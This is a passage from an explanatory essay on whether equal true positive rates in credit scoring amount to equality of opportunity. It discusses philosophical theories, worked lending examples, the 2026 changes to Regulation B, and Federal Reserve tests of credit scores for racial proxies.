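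The difference in who has a credit record seems to have narrowed. In the 2007 report, black people were twice as likely as white people to lack at least one of the two commercial scores. In Bakker and colleagues' data, 94% of black people have a credit file by age 30, compared with 91% of everyone. Counting people without a score as zero lowers the median by about 20 points for both black and white people, so the gap between their medians barely changes. The scores have also changed. VantageScore 4.0 covers people with thinner files than some competing scores do, and it no longer includes medical debts in collection.

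Blattner and Nelson put all minorities in one group, so they did not test the TransRisk finding that the score is less accurate for Asian people than for white people. The profit figures from the 2016 case study, such as the 7.2% cost of equal opportunity, also remain untested. To recalculate them, a researcher would need each group's newer score distribution and its repayment rate at every score.

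Outsiders cannot easily get those numbers. The Census Bureau holds Bakker and colleagues' individual records under confidentiality rules, and Blattner and Nelson's records come from commercial databases. Bakker and colleagues have published county figures on scores, delinquencies and balances by race and parents' income on the public Opportunity Atlas website. For example, people who grew up in Bergen County, New Jersey, have an average score of 724, and those who grew up in the city of Baltimore have an average of 627. But average scores and delinquency rates are not enough to draw an ROC curve or choose a cut-off, so researchers who want to compute equal opportunity from public data still have reason to use the tables from 2003.

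## Whether equal true positive rates amount to equality of opportunity

In the newer credit files, as in the 2003 tables, black people who later repay start out with lower scores than white people who later repay, so a lender with one cut-off refuses a larger share of them. Hardt and colleagues named the rule that equalizes these refusal rates "equal opportunity", but philosophers had long used the phrase for several ideals that would require different things of a lender.

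### Three older ideals

The least demanding ideal is careers open to talents, which Richard Arneson's *Equality of Opportunity* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls formal equality of opportunity. Anyone may apply for a desirable position, the selectors consider only relevant merits, and the best qualified applicant gets it. In lending, the relevant merit is presumably the chance of repaying. A lender that ignores race and uses one cut-off meets this ideal if its score measures that chance reasonably well, but lowering the cut-off for one race appears to violate it.

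Bernard Williams illustrated how little this ideal can amount to with a hereditary warrior class that opens its ranks to anyone who passes a test of strength. The test measures strength accurately, but only the rich feed their children well enough to pass, so the same families stay in power. John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is meant to rule this out. It requires that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Rawls was writing about offices and positions in a whole society, so applying his principle to one bank's loans takes it beyond its original scope.

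The economist John Roemer, in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), separates people's circumstances, which they can't be held responsible for, from their effort. He sorts people with the same circumstances into "types" and measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose effort means the share of bills someone paid on time last year, and the median is 98% in a well-off type and 90% in a poor one. By Roemer's measure, someone in the poor type who paid 93% has tried harder than someone in the well-off type who paid 97%. He uses rank within a type because growing up among people who pay late is itself a circumstance.

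In Roemer's theory, people at the same percentile of their types would ideally get the same outcome. For a lender, this leads to demographic parity, because if people at each percentile have the same chance of a loan whatever their type, the lender must accept the same share of each type. Roemer had public policy in mind, such as spending on schools, so it doesn't follow that he would want a bank to do this. But his theory doesn't lead to equal true positive rates unless repayment itself, rather than a person's rank, measures effort.

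*A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2019) connects such theories to the statistical criteria. In its framework, opportunity is equal if people who are alike in what they are accountable for face the same distribution of benefits, whatever their other characteristics. If people are accountable only for whether they repay, the result is equalized odds, or equal opportunity when the comparison covers only repayers. If everyone is equally deserving of a loan, the result is demographic parity. Heidari and colleagues class both as Rawlsian. They match equal predictive values to Roemer's kind of theory. This differs from the result above because they use the prediction as the measure of effort. They also show in experiments that a criterion whose moral assumption is false can do serious harm to the disadvantaged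 group.

On this account, equal true positive rates amount to a kind of equality of opportunity, but only if one accepts that repayment is the right thing to hold people accountable for.

### The argument in premises

As a moral requirement, the criterion rests on an argument like this:

1. People who would repay a loan have a claim to one.
2. The claim is equally strong in every group.
3. A lender that satisfies equally strong claims at a lower rate in one group wrongs the people in that group.

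So a lender with unequal true positive rates wrongs someone.

Sune Holm, in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), bases the argument on John Broome's theory of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good when there is a reason, owed to that person, for them to have it, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. On Holm's reading, supporters of the rival statistical criteria agree about what fairness is but disagree about what grounds a claim. Those who favor equal true positive rates think the actual outcome does, while those who favor equal predictive values think the prediction does. Holm believes this interpretation strengthens the case for criteria based on outcomes.

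### Claims that depend on the future

When a lender decides on an application, nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. This alone does not refute the first premise, because people can have claims that others cannot verify. An innocent defendant has a claim to be acquitted even if the jury can't tell that he is innocent.

But innocence is a fact about the past, while repayment depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Suppose two applicants have the same income, habits and savings, and each has an 80% chance of repaying. A year later, one loses her job when her employer closes, and she defaults, while the other repays. According to the first premise, only the other applicant had a claim to a loan when they applied, although nothing relevant distinguished them then. More plausibly, their claims were equal because their chances were equal. If so, lenders should treat people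 with equal chances alike, which is the argument for a single risk threshold. True positive rates would then have no moral importance of their own.

A supporter of the criterion can reply that an 80% chance of repayment partly reflects the lender's ignorance. Some applicants are already reliable when they apply, and later repayment is evidence of that. The premise then holds for reliable people, provided that repayment is equally good evidence of reliability in every group. But a reliable person with no savings is more likely to default after losing a job than one with savings. If one group has less wealth, more of its reliable people will appear in the data as defaulters, and the true positive rate will not count them.

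A private bank does not obviously owe a loan to everyone who would repay it, in the way that a court owes every innocent defendant an acquittal. A weaker premise is that a lender serving repayers in one group owes the same consideration to repayers in other groups. This is easier to accept, but it makes the argument depend more on the third premise, about comparisons between groups.

The TransRisk data add a practical difficulty. They record whether a person defaulted on any account, so someone who would have repaid the loan in question but left a medical bill unpaid appears to have no claim to equal opportunity under this criterion.

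### Repayment under unjust circumstances

The second premise, that repayment means the same thing in every group, is false in the following example. Two neighborhoods each have 100 equally careful people, and 30 people in each have an emergency, such as a large medical bill.

| | Richer neighborhood | Poorer neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency, repay | 70 | 70 |
| Emergency, repay with relatives' help | 27 | 0 |
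| Emergency, default | 3 | 30 |
| Accepted by a lender with perfect foresight | 97 | 70 |
| True positive rate | 97/97 = 100% | 70/70 = 100% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But equally careful people had a 97% chance of a loan in one neighborhood and 70% in the other, and the difference comes entirely from their relatives' money. If loans were among the goods that Rawls's principle covers, it would forbid this difference. The criterion does not detect the difference because it compares only people who repay, and the people who lost out are defaulters.

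Income and wealth accounted for part of the racial gap in repayment that Bakker and colleagues found, which is some evidence that such circumstances matter in real credit data.

Injustice could also give some borrowers who repay a stronger claim to a loan than others. Someone who kept paying after an emergency by taking a second job has arguably done more to earn the next loan than someone whose parents covered the bill. If the first kind of borrower is more common in the disadvantaged group, equal true positive rates would give that group too few loans.

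Defenders of the second premise usually argue that governments are responsible for the distribution of wealth, and lenders for treating repayers alike. This is a reasonable view of a bank's duties, but it means that a bank could fully meet them in a society where opportunity was very unequal, as in the example. Calling the criterion "equality of opportunity" without qualification would then be misleading.

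### Claims to an average

According to the third premise, the people in the group with the lower rate are wronged. In the two-group example, the lender refused 20 repayers in group 2. It could satisfy equal opportunity by turning away a random third of the people it used to accept in group 1, which would lower that group's rate to 60%, the same as group 2's. The 20 repayers would still have no loans. If the lender had wronged them before, it would have stopped doing so without changing anything for them. Holm discusses a version of this levelling-down objection.

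Taking away an advantage can resolve some complaints about fairness. If a teacher gives one class an extra hour for an exam, the other class has a complaint, and the teacher can end it by taking the hour away. But every student in the first class gets the extra hour, whereas a true positive rate describes a group and not any individual in it. With fixed cut-offs, a repayer in group 2 is certain to get a loan if she scores above the cut-off and certain not to if she scores below it. The 60% chance applies only to an imaginary applicant about whom we know nothing except her group and that she will repay.

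Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) contains the best-known argument against the premise. In its example, everyone holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and each person is assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor ignores the rooms and predicts heads if the chance on the label is above 50%. The table gives the results expected from the labels.

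| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Heads among those predicted tails | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/10 = 40% |

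The predictor uses the best information that could exist, applies it to everyone in the same way, and leaves no room for prejudice. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Since it violates equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, he argues that none of these can be necessary for fairness. Of the main criteria he considers, this leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement.

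The base rates in the two rooms are equal, so the example does more than repeat the impossibility theorems. The true positive rates differ only because the chances in room B are closer to 50%. If one person with a 75% coin moved from room A to room B, the rates would become about 89% and 63%, though nobody's coin or prediction had changed. To raise room B's true positive rate to 90%, the predictor would have to predict heads for three-quarters of its 40% coins, only because they were in room B.

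Robert Long similarly argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equalizing false positive rates is morally irrelevant. The same reasoning seems to apply to true positive rates, which also depend on how risk is spread within a group.

### Whether people are like coins

In *People Are Not Coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden that predictions about coins and borrowers differ in a morally important way. A coin's label describes that coin, but a credit score describes what happened to other people with similar files. A criterion that is unnecessary for predictions about coins might therefore still be necessary for predictions about borrowers. Unlike someone holding a coin, an applicant who was refused a loan but would have repaid it can object to being judged by other people's defaults.

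A change to Hedden's example shows what the reply achieves. Suppose every coin in room B has either two heads or two tails, and each coin's label gives only the share of two-headed coins in its batch. The table of results stays the same. But now four people whose coins were bound to land heads got a prediction of tails, because nobody had looked at the coins themselves. They can complain about poor information, which nobody in the original example could.

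The gap in true positive rates is 30 points in both versions, so it can't show on its own whether anyone has been treated unfairly. The gap is more worrying when a lender knows less about one group than another. Blattner and Nelson estimate that scores contain more random error for minority mortgage applicants, which is evidence of such a difference. The obvious remedy is to look at the coins or, in lending, to collect better information. Changing the cut-offs at most makes the lender bear the financial cost of its poor information until it collects better.

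Deborah Hellman comes close to this position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. To assess decisions, she compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. She thinks a difference in this ratio isn't unfair in itself but is a reason to suspect unfairness.

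Hellman's measure can lead to a different conclusion from equal true positive rates. At the original cut-off in the two-group example, the lender accepts 8 defaulters and refuses 8 repayers in group 1, a ratio of 1 to 1. In group 2 it accepts 5 defaulters and refuses 20 repayers, a ratio of 1 to 4, which suggests that it is too strict with group 2. After it lowers group 2's cut-off to satisfy equal opportunity, it accepts 15 defaulters and refuses 5 repayers there, a ratio of 3 to 1. Group 1's ratio is still 1 to 1, so Hellman's measure would now suggest that the lender is too strict with group 1.

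*Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment* (Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, 2025) argues that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in different groups, not on the outcomes it produces for them. The decision-maker's thresholds show how much it cares. If it demands stronger evidence before helping members of one group, it is giving their interests less weight, and those members have reason to resent it.

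This test favors a single risk threshold, but in the earlier example of groups L and H, the best cut-offs under equal opportunity were a 64.6% chance of repayment for group L and 74.7% for group H. A lender that chose these cut-offs without a fairness rule would be acting as if accepting a defaulter were about 1.8 times as bad as refusing a repayer in group L, and about 3 times as bad in group H. It would therefore be giving a refused repayer in group L about 1.6 times the weight of one in group H. Equal true positive rates don't by themselves justify that extra weight, so a defender of equal opportunity would have to say why it is fair, perhaps because group L has suffered an injustice.

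### The same score, a different answer

Another, more direct complaint about separate cut-offs is that a lender can turn down a better risk because of the applicant's group. With the cut-offs just described, an applicant in group L with a 66% chance of repaying gets a loan, and an applicant in group H with a 72% chance does not. The second applicant would have got the loan as a member of group L. When the groups are races, this looks like plain racial discrimination.

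A common reply is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. If scores understate one group's chance of repaying, its members repay more often than others with the same score, and a lower cut-off for them corrects the error. People with the same real chance of repaying would then get the same decision, and the applicant from the other group would have no grounds for complaint.

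The reply is sound when its factual assumption is true, but the assumption is false in both the 2003 data and Bakker and colleagues' newer files, where black and Hispanic people defaulted more often than white people with the same score. Correcting for this difference would raise the cut-offs for black and Hispanic people, whereas equal opportunity would lower them.

Supporters could reply that lenders may have caused some of these extra defaults by charging black borrowers higher interest. The gap in defaults might shrink if everyone borrowed on the same terms. But this argument could justify a lower cut-off only if the gap reversed, and nothing in the data suggests that it would.

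Anyone who defends lower cut-offs for black applicants has to admit that they treat some people with the same risk differently because of race, and has to justify this. One justification is that repayers in a group with many defaulters bear the burden of the lender's uncertainty, and that it is fairer to share this burden. Another is that the lower scores result from past discrimination. Both are serious arguments for a form of affirmative action, but they need the same support as any such policy. Statistics on scores, groups and outcomes can't establish whether that support exists, as the two imaginary worlds of profiling and wealth showed.

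### Race in American lending law

A United States lender that set separate cut-offs by race would break the law, whatever its reasons. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race and several other characteristics in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011. A creditor may not consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law specifically allows it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The CFPB revised other parts of the regulation in 2026 but did not change this provision.

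The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* allows a statistical scoring system to use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. Under the commentary, a lender that treats applicants differently on a prohibited basis engages in disparate treatment, which is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate. One example is a lender that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant. The same rule generally applies when a lender relaxes its standards only for the minority applicant.

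Until 2026, Regulation B also recognized disparate impact, or the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be illegal because of its results. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, describe the three questions that courts and agencies ask:

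1. Does the policy affect a protected group disproportionately?
2. Does it have a substantial, legitimate justification?
3. Would a less discriminatory alternative achieve the same objectives?

Suppose a court applied these questions to the original cut-off in the two-group example. The lender accepts 80% of group 1 and 35% of group 2, a large difference. The lender would reply that the cut-off predicts repayment and maximizes profit. The loose cut-off would narrow the difference, with 90% and 55% accepted, but it would reduce profit by $3,000, so the lender could argue that it does not achieve the same objectives. Better data on group 2 would be a stronger alternative, because the lender could then accept 50% of group 2 and, if the data were cheap enough, earn more than before.

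The effects test therefore never required equal true positive rates, as equal opportunity does. Its first question is usually about acceptance rates, as in demographic parity, and the second lets a lender keep unequal rates that it can justify. But the third question gave lenders a reason to look for models that predicted default equally well and refused fewer minority applicants, and such models would often have reduced the gap in true positive rates too.

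Proving discrimination was difficult without data on applicants' race. Sandy and colleagues mention *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), about a scoring system for credit applications that gave some Atlanta ZIP codes a low rating. The plaintiff plotted acceptance rates against the percentage of nonwhite residents in each ZIP code. The court held that this did not establish even an initial case.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

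The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and in force since July 21, removed the effects test. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for this test. Neutral criteria are illegal only if they function as proxies for a protected characteristic and a lender designed or applied them intending to help or hurt people because of that characteristic.

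The CFPB's main argument is about wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, but the credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. When the Federal Reserve adopted the effects test in 1977, it relied on reports from Congress, including a Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB considers this evidence too weak to outweigh the text.

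It also raises the concern that the effects test could lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, to avoid liability. This is a version of the same-score objection, since a lender that adjusted its cut-off until the racial gap looked acceptable would be basing its standards on race. An industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. That incentive isn't enough in the two-group example, where a profit-maximizing lender still refuses 20 of the 50 creditworthy borrowers in group 2 because it doesn't know which ones they are.

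The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, and adopted it as proposed. Fair housing groups sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, as Casey (2026) reported in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*. In the complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) and its fellow plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. On October 29, Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had filed another suit in federal court in Massachusetts.

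The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and the CFPB acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what a law means. The Act protects lenders from civil liability if they follow the official commentary in good faith.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows such claims, and a CFPB rule can't change that. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. The mortgage industry is contesting New Jersey's rule, which it claims pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026),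 in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

### Lawful ways to pursue equal rates

Before 2026, special purpose credit programs came closest to a legal form of separate cut-offs. A bank could write a plan for lending to a class of people who, under its usual standards, probably would not get credit or would get it on worse terms, and it could require participants to share a characteristic such as race. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex in this way. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as age, but they need evidence that, without the program, each borrower would not have received the credit because of that characteristic. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the changes practically eliminate for-profit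 programs for groups that lenders have historically underserved.

Regulation B allows lenders to use otherwise forbidden information to test their own compliance. A lender could therefore estimate its true positive rates by race to measure equal opportunity, but it couldn't use an applicant's race to equalize the rates.

A lender could respond to a gap in true positive rates by collecting better data about everyone or by choosing a more accurate model that doesn't use race. Hellman argues that the law is less of an obstacle to such work than many people assume, because using race while designing an algorithm is not always disparate treatment. But she was writing in 2020 about antidiscrimination law in general, and the wording of Regulation B is strict. The 2026 exception for intentional proxies adds another risk. If a lender set lower cut-offs for certain neighborhoods to accept more black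 repayers, a court might decide that it was intentionally using neighborhood as a proxy to help people because of their race.

### Testing credit scores for proxies

A score that leaves out race could still use facts that predict default only because they are correlated with race. Federal Reserve economists therefore refitted the Fed's own scoring model to people of a single race.

An invented example shows the logic of their test. Two groups have 100 people each, and 80 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2 repay. Twenty people in group 1 and 80 in group 2 hold a particular store card, and within each group, holding the card is unrelated to repayment.

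| | Have the card | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 16 of 20 repay (80%) | 64 of 80 repay (80%) |
| Group 2 | 40 of 80 repay (50%) | 10 of 20 repay (50%) |
| Both groups together | 56 of 100 repay (56%) | 74 of 100 repay (74%) |

A model built from everyone's records would subtract points for having the card, because cardholders repay 18 percentage points less often. The card would get no weight in a model built from group 1 alone. A fact that loses its weight when the model is built from a single group was serving as a proxy for the group.

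The economists started with 312 summary facts about each person's credit history, such as the number of accounts or the time since the last late payment. Most correlated much more strongly with default than with race. The main exceptions were some facts about past payments, whose correlation with being black came close to 0.1. Besides recalculating the weights of the facts in the original model, they rebuilt the model from the start, including the choice of facts, in settings that removed the influence of race. The scores again barely changed, and the economists found no fact that was in the model because of its correlation with race. The results for sex were similar.

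The only proxy the tests detected was the average age of a person's accounts, which was a proxy for the person's own age. Using account age also seemed to lower the scores of immigrants, especially recent ones, whose credit histories are short for their age.

The economists report little or no evidence of disparate impact by race, but they use the term more narrowly than the law does. They count a fact as having a disparate impact if it predicts default partly by standing in for a group. The first legal question is only whether a policy affects a group disproportionately, and a credit score with an average gap of 28 points between black and white people plainly does. The finding would help a lender with the second legal question, because it suggests that the facts in the score predict default in their own right.

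A late payment lowers the score of a white person and a black person by about the same amount, and for nearly the same statistical reason, but black people are more likely to have late payments on file. Someone who thinks that discrimination consists of using race or a substitute for it will find little to object to in the Federal Reserve's model, but a follower of Rawls will want to know why the payment records differ in the first place. The economists' tests weren't designed to explain the difference.
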